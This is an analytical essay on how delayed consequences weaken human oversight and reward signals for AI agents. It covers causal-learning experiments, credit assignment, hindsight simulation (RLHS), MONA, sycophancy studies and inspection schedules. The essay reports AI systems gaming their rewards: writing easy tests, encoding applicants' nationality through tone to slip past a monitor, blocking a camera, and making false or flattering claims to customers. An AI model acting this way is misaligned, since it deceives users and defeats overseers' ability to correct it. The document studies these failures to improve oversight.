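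The factory also shows how a shorter lag can make it easier to assign blame. Before the programme, large piles of half-finished parts waited between machines, and a faulty machine could turn out many bad parts, each a latent defect, before anyone further down the line noticed. With smaller piles, a bad part reaches the next machine sooner, when fewer other things have changed since it was made.

Something similar could happen with an AI agent. Suppose the billing agent makes 20 changes a day and spends a fifth of its time testing them. The overseer tells it to work faster, so it stops testing and makes 25. She sees a 25 percent gain the same day, and the extra defects surface a month later. By then she may have switched to a new version of the model and may blame that instead of her instruction. If the agent has to spend time on repairs, its output falls and she has a reason to tell it to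 hurry again. Unlike a manager who relies on what workers tell her, she could see from the agent's log that it had stopped testing, but only if she thought to look.

### A gap of a few seconds

People can miss a causal link after a much shorter delay. In a 1989 experiment, Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson asked people to judge how strongly pressing a key caused a triangle to light up on a screen. The key worked 75 percent of the time, but people no longer detected the connection once the delay exceeded two seconds, according to Buehner and May (2009) in *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*.

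That experiment may exaggerate the problem. Buehner and May (2003) point out in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality* that in tasks of this kind, a longer delay also gives people weaker evidence that the action works. So in their 2009 experiments, they controlled the evidence by having people watch a film of a tank driving across a training range and rolling over devices on the ground. An explosion followed either immediately or after a delay. The instructions mentioned that unseen aircraft might also be dropping bombs, but the devices caused every explosion in the test films.

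In one of these experiments, the devices worked half the time for some of the 24 participants and three-quarters of the time for the rest. An accurate average rating would have been about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants' ratings averaged 0.60 when explosions were immediate and 0.31 when they came five seconds late. Seeing the tank roll over 32 devices instead of 16 did not make their ratings of delayed explosions more accurate.

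People shifted blame from the devices to other causes. In another experiment, longer delays made people rate explosions as more likely to happen without a device. Some participants had read that the devices might be either mines or a form of protection. In three of the four delayed conditions, their average ratings were slightly negative, meaning that on average they judged the devices to be protecting the tank, even though the devices were causing the explosions.

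Delay also makes it harder to tell a reliable cause from a less reliable one. In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, people distinguished more clearly between a cause that worked 75 percent of the time and one that worked 50 percent of the time when the effect was immediate than when it came two or five seconds later. An overseer who compares two ways of instructing an agent by results that arrive late could have the same difficulty.

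People consider how reliably a cause works, rather than just blaming whatever happened last. Buehner and McGregor (2009), in *Contingency and Contiguity Trade-Offs in Causal Induction*, showed students four UFOs signalling to a gate. One UFO opened the gate more often but after a longer delay, another opened it less often but within half a second, and the other two had no effect. The students had to pick the UFO they would use to open the gate. When the more reliable UFO took 2.5 seconds, 48 of 65 students chose it and 15 chose the quicker one. When it took four seconds, 33 chose it and 27 chose the quicker one, which is no clear preference. Very few chose a UFO that did nothing. When the two working UFOs were equally reliable, most students chose the quicker one.

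### Expecting the delay

People can still connect events more than a few seconds apart, such as sowing a seed in spring and seeing a plant in summer. The 2003 experiments showed that delay does less harm to causal judgement when people expect it. In the tank film, some participants read that the devices might be sensors that called in a missile from several miles away. Of these participants, those who saw a five-second delay first gave nearly accurate ratings throughout, while those who saw immediate explosions first got no benefit from the explanation.

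The groups in this comparison were small, with about a dozen people for each starting condition and fewer for each explanation. If the result holds for overseers, telling them once that defects take 30 days to surface may not be enough. An agent also makes mistakes that show immediately, such as a crash, and a few of these early on could lead an overseer to expect all its mistakes to show immediately. But this extrapolates a long way, from a five-second film to a month of software work, and an overseer can look things up, which a person watching the film could not.

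### Judging a decision by how it turned out

An overseer who finds the right step may still judge it unfairly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the decision-maker's thinking and competence higher when the result was good. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, also found that results influenced the ratings.

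It isn't always a mistake to judge by results. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have made a decision carefully or carelessly, and that careful decisions fail 10 percent of the time and careless ones 30 percent. If all the overseer knows is that the decision failed, the chance that it was careless rises from 50 to 75 percent:

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75.

But if she has already seen from the log that the agent checked everything it could, she learns nothing more from the failure about how carefully the agent decided, and rating it lower because of the failure would be outcome bias.

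Good results can also mislead an overseer. Suppose the agent deletes an old backup without checking whether anyone needs it. The decision looks fine until someone tries to restore a file, which may happen months later or never. The longer the harm takes to surface, the longer the careless step looks successful, and an overseer who judges by results will approve more steps like it in the meantime.

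### Tracing a failure back

To assign blame correctly, an overseer needs to know what the agent did, which later work relied on it, and what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Suppose again that the billing agent makes 20 changes a day, and that a change from day 1 causes an invoice to fail on the morning of day 31. The agent's log by then lists 600 changes. If the overseer works backwards through it, she has to check 580 changes before she reaches day 1.

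A dependency record, which lists the earlier work that each piece of work relies on, could shorten this search. If the invoice uses a tax calculation that the agent changed four times during the month, she can start with those four changes. But the record shows only which changes could have affected the invoice. It can also miss a dependency, for example when the agent acted on something it had read earlier without noting the source.

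A counterfactual rerun tests whether a change caused the failure. The overseer runs the failed invoice through an older version of the software, with the date set to day 31. If the invoice comes out right, the fault entered after that version; otherwise it was already there. She can find the change among 600 in no more than 10 runs by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. This works as long as the invoice comes out right in every version before the change and wrong in every version after it.

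Removing one change at a time doesn't always identify the faulty one. If two changes would each have spoiled the invoice, removing either one still leaves it wrong, so the test would wrongly rule out both. If the invoice fails only when both are present, removing either one fixes it, and the test can't show which one to keep.

Rerunning the agent is harder than rerunning its software, because a model may act differently each time. To test whether the agent's decision to skip the tax rules caused the fault, the overseer could restart it from that point 20 times with the original decision and 20 times with the rules provided. If 14 runs in the first set fail and 5 in the second, the decision raised the failure rate from 25 to 70 percent, although it still might not have caused this particular failure. She would have to run the test in an isolated copy of the system, because a rerun that sent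 real invoices would do more damage.

None of the experiments described here gave people such records for an AI agent's work, but laboratory studies offer some indirect support. Before the tank film, some participants watched a minute in which the tank crossed no devices and nothing exploded, which made it less plausible that aircraft were responsible. Among people who started with delayed explosions, those who had seen this minute rated the devices about as highly with a five-second delay as with none. The minute worked like a simple control run, but the groups were again small, and people who started with immediate explosions did not benefit. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, a signal between an action and its outcome raised people's causal ratings with a six-second delay but not with a two-second one. A record of intermediate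 results might help an overseer in a similar way.

Parakh and Feigh recommend interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the outcome, but they haven't tested one, and extra information can make people's decisions worse. A complete log isn't enough to establish where a failure began, either. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, human annotators and Claude often disagreed about this.

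## What do AI systems learn when raters cannot see the consequences?

An overseer who misjudges an agent's decision can change her mind when she sees its consequences. But if developers have already trained the model on her rating, her mistake will have affected how the model behaves. The evidence on this comes from AI systems themselves, although many of the raters were simulated and most of the tasks were far shorter than a long-horizon agent's.

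### How a forecast becomes a reward

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and none of the three in the shop has that resolution. She talks to two versions of a shopping assistant. One tells her the truth, and she buys nothing. The other claims that the cheapest set has 8K resolution. She is 90 percent sure this is true and decides to buy the set. She rates both conversations before the television arrives.

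Say that a television that meets her needs is worth 1 to her, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The honest conversation is worth 0. Her forecast for the other is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Developers who train a reward model commonly assume that a rater's choice depends on the difference in value between the two outputs:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)).

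With these numbers, she prefers the false claim 69 percent of the time. If she rated the conversations after delivery, the false claim would be worth −1 and she would prefer it only 27 percent of the time.

A reward model trained on many early ratings will therefore score confident claims above honest but disappointing answers, and reinforcement learning will make the assistant more likely to make confident claims. Any wording that raises the customer's forecast raises the reward, whatever the television's actual resolution. This happens even if the customer reasons well, because she bases her forecast on what the assistant told her.

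### Why a late penalty barely reaches the step that earned it

Developers could instead wait for the consequences and subtract a penalty when they arrive. But many training methods discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps after an action by *γ*^*k*, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. This discounting is separate from any impatience on the overseer's part.

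At the billing agent's 20 changes a day, with each change counted as one step, a failure 30 days later is 600 steps away.

| *γ* | Weight after 20 steps (1 day) | Weight after 600 steps (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *γ* = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for the failed invoice shrinks to 0.24 when discounted back to the faulty change, so a reward of 1 for passing the tests that day would outweigh it.

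Setting *γ* to 1 removes the discount, but a penalty on day 31 still won't affect the reward if the training run ends on day 1. Even when the outcome arrives in time, the algorithm has to assign credit for it to each step. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does this. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Every action in an attempt gets that same score.

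If three runs succeed with a reward of 1 and a fourth fails with a reward of 0, every action in the successful runs gets a score of +0.58, even a careless one, and every action in the failed run gets −1.73. If the defects haven't surfaced and all four runs get a reward of 1, every action scores 0, so training on these runs does not discourage the defects.

With enough runs, some of these errors average out, because careless steps should appear more often in runs that fail. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes equal credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter runs, and finds that the problem worsens as runs become more complex.

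Tan and colleagues try to identify the important steps in hindsight. After a run succeeds, they add the outcome to the model's prompt and have the model estimate how likely each action was, given that outcome. Actions that score above the run's average get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 66.1 to 73.8 percent in a simulated online shop and from 77.6 to 91.4 percent in a set of household tasks.

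The method is better suited to finding why a run succeeded than why it failed. It multiplies each action's hindsight score by the final reward, so if a failed run earns 0, every action in it gets 0 and the mistake can't be singled out. In successful runs, Tan and colleagues deliberately ignore negative hindsight signals, so a careless step that did no visible harm keeps the credit it got from the run as a whole.

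Other methods could identify a damaging step more directly. *GraphHCA* (2026) divides the chance of success after a step by the chance before it, so a step that cuts the chance from 80 to 40 percent gets a ratio of one half. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) takes an action that worked in one run, tries it when another run reaches a matching decision, and compares how the two branches end. This resembles the counterfactual reruns an overseer could use to find what made an invoice fail.

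These methods still depend on what counts as success. In the standard setup that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, a run gets a single reward of 0 or 1, based on its final answer. Dividing that reward more accurately among the run's steps can't add a penalty for something that happens after the run. If the billing agent gets a 1 because its tests pass, a better method will only credit more precisely the steps that made them pass.

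### Rating after a simulated outcome

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) changes when the rating happens. The user makes a decision based on the AI's advice, a simulator works out what follows, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues base the method on the difference between two values, which in simplified form are

foresight value = sum over all *s* of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

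hindsight value = sum over all *s* of *w*(*s*) × *U*(*s*).

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and *U*(*s*) is how much the user can expect to benefit from then on if *s* is true. The user's probability for *s* after the conversation is *b*(*s*), and the simulator's is *w*(*s*). For the customer who believed the false claim, the foresight value is 0.8. A simulator that knows the television's real resolution gives a hindsight value of −1.

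The AI can change *b* by what it says, but it can't change *w* if the simulator doesn't use its claims about the product. Developers can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. An error in the simulator then gives the AI no reason to mislead the customer, because misleading her won't change the simulator's estimate of the television. The conversation still affects what she buys, as it should.

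In the main experiment, an assistant helped a customer choose among three products. The assistant could see a table listing each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask for this information. The customer needed one particular feature and in some cases also wanted the lowest price. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the needed feature had a utility of −1. For a product with the feature, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

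A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the simulator. It talked to the assistants of two shops, chose what to buy, and gave a preference between the two shops' service. In ordinary training it gave this preference before seeing the outcome, while in the version called partial hindsight it first saw the outcome of its own purchase. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training. The table shows the results for an assistant based on Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

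| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During ordinary training, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. By the end, they were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. The small simulator worked nearly as well as the large one. Results were similar with a second training method, where true utility rose from −0.51 to 0.18, and in tasks where the assistant recommended restaurants or courses.

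### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants based on Llama-3-8B, one with ordinary training and one trained with hindsight, on 200 people recruited online. They drew ten shopping scenarios from their test set and had ten people use each assistant in each scenario. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, got replies that the assistant had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

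| | Ordinary training | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the first ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants, or would have slightly preferred the worse one. The first rating correlated significantly with true utility only among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant rather than the ordinary one, probably because its satisfied customers had more often heard the truth.

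This study is the most direct evidence that early ratings can hide harm from the people who train an AI system. But it tests the effect of learning an outcome without a real delay. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, and the purchase was imaginary. Someone who discovers a fault a month later might have forgotten the advice or might blame something else, as people did in the experiments on delayed causes. The study also used only ten scenarios, with 20 people in each, so it provides less evidence of how the result would vary across shopping problems than 200 separate problems would.

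The simulated raters have a similar limitation. In another test, 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority preference matched the model's every time. This is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 80 percent. Both assistants were small, and current agents are far more capable, which could make them better at both helping and persuading users.

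### What the simulator has to foresee

In the shopping task, the simulator could check the outcome against a table. A simulator for the billing agent would have to predict that a change made today will cause an incorrect invoice in 30 days. Running the software with the date moved forward might reveal this, but asking another model whether the code looks safe would just replace the overseer's forecast with that model's. If the simulator always misses a type of defect, the ratings will not penalize it, so the agent has no reason to avoid the defect or to hide it from the simulator.

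The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on the error that remains after *N* steps of hindsight, and this limit shrinks in proportion to *γ*^(*N*+1). If each step is a day and *γ* is 0.99, up to 73 percent of the largest possible difference between two policies could lie beyond day 30, and up to 2.5 percent could lie beyond a year. These are worst cases, and the real error depends on when the harm happens. For the billing software, a simulation that stopped at day 29 would show no failures.

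Raters can also penalise only what the simulation shows them. In one failure the researchers report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that a $950 model was the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had the racks. The customer bought the more expensive model and could confirm that it had what she needed, but she could not learn about the cheaper one from her own purchase. With oracle hindsight, the rater sees all the relevant information and would have known about the cheaper model, but real users rarely get that information.

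### Approval one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) start from nearly the opposite concern, that an agent rewarded for outcomes will learn to produce outcomes that only look good. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent must combine at least two steps because none would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and later hand in work that passes it.

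Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes later rewards from the calculation. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximise

reward now + *γ* × next reward + *γ*² × the one after + …

whereas MONA looks for actions that maximise

reward now + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects, made without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but training rewards each step only if the overseer already considers it sensible. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is for agents to make long-term plans that humans can predict, even when humans can't tell that an agent has behaved badly.

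The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

| Setting | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code to pass them | Easy tests and poor code | Better tests and better code |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions ignore nationality |
| Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |

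In the coding task, the agent earned a reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but easy tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, already programmed well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This instruction may have affected what it learned.

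The loan task shows how training on outcomes can produce the wrong behaviour. In the training data, an applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The agent first wrote a summary of the application without stating the nationality, then made a decision from that summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary was more doubtful for an English teacher than for a Welsh one with identical finances. The monitor rarely flagged the summaries, but changing the nationality changed the decisions. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the agent performed about as well as possible without using it.

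Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps, so the comparison is good evidence that the later rewards caused the hacking in these tasks. But the two language-model tasks had just two steps each, and the longer task took place on a small grid.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for the grid task from the original researchers' released data. A neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. The MONA training used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath then replaced this with approval from a model that had learned to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best version still didn't hack, but it did what the designers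 intended in only 11.9 percent of cases. It had probably not learned the task, because it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result therefore can't show whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. The standard example is move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer giving approval move by move would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but in 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time.

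Approval doesn't have to be perfect. With random noise added to approval in the grid task, the agent needed to plan further ahead to succeed, but even with a lot of noise there was a planning horizon at which it did the task without hacking. However, unlike random noise, delay neglect would push approval in the same direction every time.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward by itself. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that its next action will turn out well. The same incentive led the shopping assistant to lie about the television.

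### Foresight as the danger and as the safeguard

Raters don't need to predict consequences under RLHS, whereas MONA's safety depends on the overseer's foresight. Each method did well where the signal it used was the more trustworthy one. In the shop, the simulator could reliably check whether a product had a feature, while the customer's forecast was easy to manipulate. In the loan task, the outcomes rewarded prejudice, but the overseer's rule against mentioning nationality was sound.

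Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. They had a model that was no longer learning make the loan decision from the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the model responded to it. They cite this as a warning about hindsight feedback in general. The outcome measure was faulty, so this doesn't contradict the shopping result. But a company may not know its outcome measure is faulty until an agent has learned to exploit it.

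Delay neglect is a more obvious problem for MONA. An overseer who relies on passing tests will approve the billing agent's defective changes. When the invoices fail a month later, MONA by design doesn't lower the reward for the changes that caused the failures, so the overseer has to change how she approves future work. If an agent orders stock for a warehouse and its overseer gives as little weight to goods already on order as the average player in the beer game, she would likewise approve orders that are too large, and the agent would learn to place them.

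Developers using RLHS could also neglect delays when they design the simulation. If they assume that effects are immediate, they may end the simulation before the harm appears. They need to notice this mistake only once and extend the simulation, while a MONA overseer has to remember the delay each time she gives approval. But a longer simulation helps only if it can represent the harm.

Farquhar and colleagues reply to RLHS directly, classifying the flattery it addresses as a single-step problem. They argue that, for future superhuman systems, it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and use other methods against single-step hacking. They would probably say something similar about delay neglect. A poor forecast can make a MONA agent less useful or lead the overseer to approve a bad action, but it doesn't reward the agent for building a hidden plan over many steps. Instead of relying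 on a quick impression, the overseer could also commission a research project or set up a prediction market, where people bet on the result, as long as the approval doesn't use the action's real outcome.

MONA addresses the concern about hidden plans well, but it doesn't prevent the billing defects, because each one is a single change that looks good when the overseer approves it. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately. That would help an overseer who can't follow a large change, but even a one-line change can take 30 days to fail, so she needs to know about the lag as well as understand the code.

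Developers might combine the two approaches by using outcomes to teach the overseer instead of the agent. She could study failures from earlier agents, learn that changes to tax rules often cause trouble a month later, and then judge new changes without waiting for their results. Her approval would still pass some information about outcomes to the agent, so the agent might learn to exploit the way she now judges changes. Neither research team tested this combination.

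### Thumbs up for a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' positive feedback.

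OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

The case fits the mechanism in the shopping experiment but doesn't isolate it. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data. The flattery was also visible from the start, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. Harm to users who acted on bad advice might have taken longer to appear, but OpenAI reports no measurements of it. The case is good evidence that approval in the moment can mislead a company about a model, but weaker evidence about the effects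 of delay.

### When users come to regret the advice

Several studies from 2026 confirm that people tend to prefer agreeable systems at first. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective assistant about 0.8 points lower for respect and 0.5 points lower for trust than a standard one, on five-point scales. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Other experiments in the paper found that sycophantic AI made interacting with people feel harder and less satisfying, an effect that a first choice between assistants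 can't reflect.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to comparing approval with regret. They used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false or to leave a moral judgement or personal decision to the AI. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of either got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

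The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had actually happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, for example to partners or relatives, and then said the words weren't really theirs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values in this way got far fewer thumbs up than average. This resembles the drop in ratings among the shoppers, but the comparison is between different conversations, not repeated ratings of the same advice. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the signs of harm often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly result from how the software identified these cases.

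The bias in users' thumbs ratings doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model was less biased towards them than the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't steer away from them either.

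Waiting for the outcome doesn't always correct a rating. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement got more thumbs up than average. Some users had cancelled subscriptions, confronted people or ended relationships because of such beliefs, and most of those users said they still held the belief instead of expressing regret. They would probably still give a favourable rating later, because they had seen the consequences without recognising that the advice caused them.

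## How often should an overseer check?

An overseer can shorten the detection delay by checking more often, because she notices a visible harm sooner. But the surfacing lag stays the same, and each check takes time she could spend on other work.

### The cheapest interval

Suppose an agent works around the clock and an overseer checks it every *T* hours, at a cost of *c* per check. The agent makes errors at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and each one does *d* dollars of damage per hour until she finds it. An error becomes visible only after a surfacing lag of *L* hours.

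The checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. An error is equally likely to become visible at any time between two checks, so on average it waits *T*/2 hours for the next one. It therefore does damage for *L* + *T*/2 hours, and the total cost per hour is

cost = *c*/*T* + *λd*(*L* + *T*/2).

A longer interval saves money on checks but leaves errors in place for longer. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

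−*c*/*T*² + *λd*/2 = 0, which gives *T* = √(2*c*/*λd*).

The lag drops out because it adds the same amount, *λdL*, whatever the interval.

If a check costs $20, the agent makes one error every 50 hours on average, and each error costs $40 an hour until it is found, the best interval between checks is about 7 hours (√50). Without a lag, the overseer then pays about $5.70 an hour, half for checks and half for undetected errors.

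| Hours between checks | Cost of checks | Cost of waiting | Total, no lag | Total, 100-hour lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $20.40 | $100.40 |
| 4 | $5.00 | $1.60 | $6.60 | $86.60 |
| 7 | $2.86 | $2.80 | $5.66 | $85.66 |
| 14 | $1.43 | $5.60 | $7.03 | $87.03 |
| 24 | $0.83 | $9.60 | $10.43 | $90.43 |

A lag of 100 hours adds $80 an hour to the total cost, however often the overseer checks. At 0.02 errors an hour, there are two latent errors at any time on average, and each costs $40 an hour. Checking more often doesn't remove them because checks can't detect them. The lag also makes the choice of interval matter much less proportionally. Doubling it from 7 to 14 hours raises the total by about a quarter without a lag, but by less than 2 percent with one.

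Shortening the lag by 10 hours would save $8 an hour, more than the overseer spends on checks and waiting combined. A much more expensive check can therefore be worth paying for if it finds errors before their effects appear. If a specialist could find every latent error by reading the code, at $500 a reading, the best interval between readings would be about 35 hours. The total cost would be about $28 an hour, a third of the cost with ordinary checks. If she missed half the errors at random in each reading, the total would still be no more than about $49 an hour. The saving would be smaller if she kept missing the same kind of error.

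### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors arise at a steady rate, that a check reveals every visible error, that repairs are immediate and free, and that damage starts when the agent makes the error. In the billing software, a defect does no damage until an invoice fails, so the *λdL* term would disappear. The lag would still do harm, because the agent would repeat the mistake for 30 days before anyone saw a reason to correct it. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that finding one error doesn't change how often the agent makes new ones.

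Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, do all their damage at once. Checking afterwards does little good, so the overseer has to approve such actions in advance or make them impossible.

Engineers have much more elaborate models of this kind. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in scheduling inspections of railway tracks, drains and factories to balance the cost of inspection against the cost of failures. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (1992) derives the cheapest schedule of random checks up to the detection of a failure, assuming that checks can become more frequent over time but not less. Such a schedule would suit an agent that becomes more error-prone the longer it runs.

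### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues developed a model specifically for AI agents. They first watched eight people use agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants usually began by checking whether the final screen looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the first wrong step, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said she would rather do the task herself than check every step.

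The model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the total time a user needs to get the task done correctly. Suppose she has verified the work up to step *i* and the next checkpoint is at step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

time to confirm step *j*
+ (chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right) × (expected time from *j* onward)
+ the sum, over each step *m* in between and step *j* itself, of (chance that *m* is the first wrong step) × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + expected time from *m* − 1 onward).

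If each step has its own chance of being right, the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one is the product of the earlier steps' chances of being right and *m*'s chance of being wrong. Dynamic programming finds the best checkpoints by working backward. It finds the best plan from the second-to-last step, uses that to find the best plan from the step before, and so on back to the start.

In a five-step example, the steps have a 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent chance of being right, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the published schedule has her check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The separate check after step 3 is odd because that step is the most reliable. Solving the published equation with these numbers instead favors waiting until step 5 after the step 2 check, which takes an expected 3.2 units, compared with 3.7 if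 the next check comes after step 3. The example therefore helps explain the method but shouldn't be copied as a schedule.

### Forty-eight people and a simulated agent

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Participants did each task once with intermediate checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54 percent), and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

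Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased task time by 4.5 percent when it came late. Most of the time saved came from the agent redoing fewer steps. Each check was also 38 percent quicker on average because the user had fewer steps to consider.

Every task in this comparison contained an error. Each participant also did one task without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time, but did it with only one kind of checking. When nothing goes wrong, an intermediate check only adds time, so the average saving in real use would be smaller. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would go right without help.

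That accuracy is already out of date. Zhou and colleagues took their per-step accuracies of 87.5 to 93 percent from trial runs of agents. They note that such values roughly fit benchmarks on which agents completed about 30 percent of multi-step tasks, and cite models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. More recent agents work for far longer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The method works with any accuracy, and better agents need fewer checks. In the simple formula, an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors needs checking only a tenth as often, or about every 71 hours instead of every 7.

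### When a clean check is wrong

The model assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether the work is right. Once she approves a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct too, so if something goes wrong later, she searches only the steps after her last approval. This saves time when errors are visible. But an overseer who ran the billing software's tests at the end of day 30 would approve all 90 latent defects. When the first invoices failed the next morning, she would search only the changes made since her check and miss the cause.

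Overseers can miss even visible errors. In 5 of the 40 trials in the early study, participants failed to identify an existing error. Two of these trials involved booking a hotel, and it wasn't clear what counted as a mistake. In the other three, participants watching the cooking game knew the result was wrong but had overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

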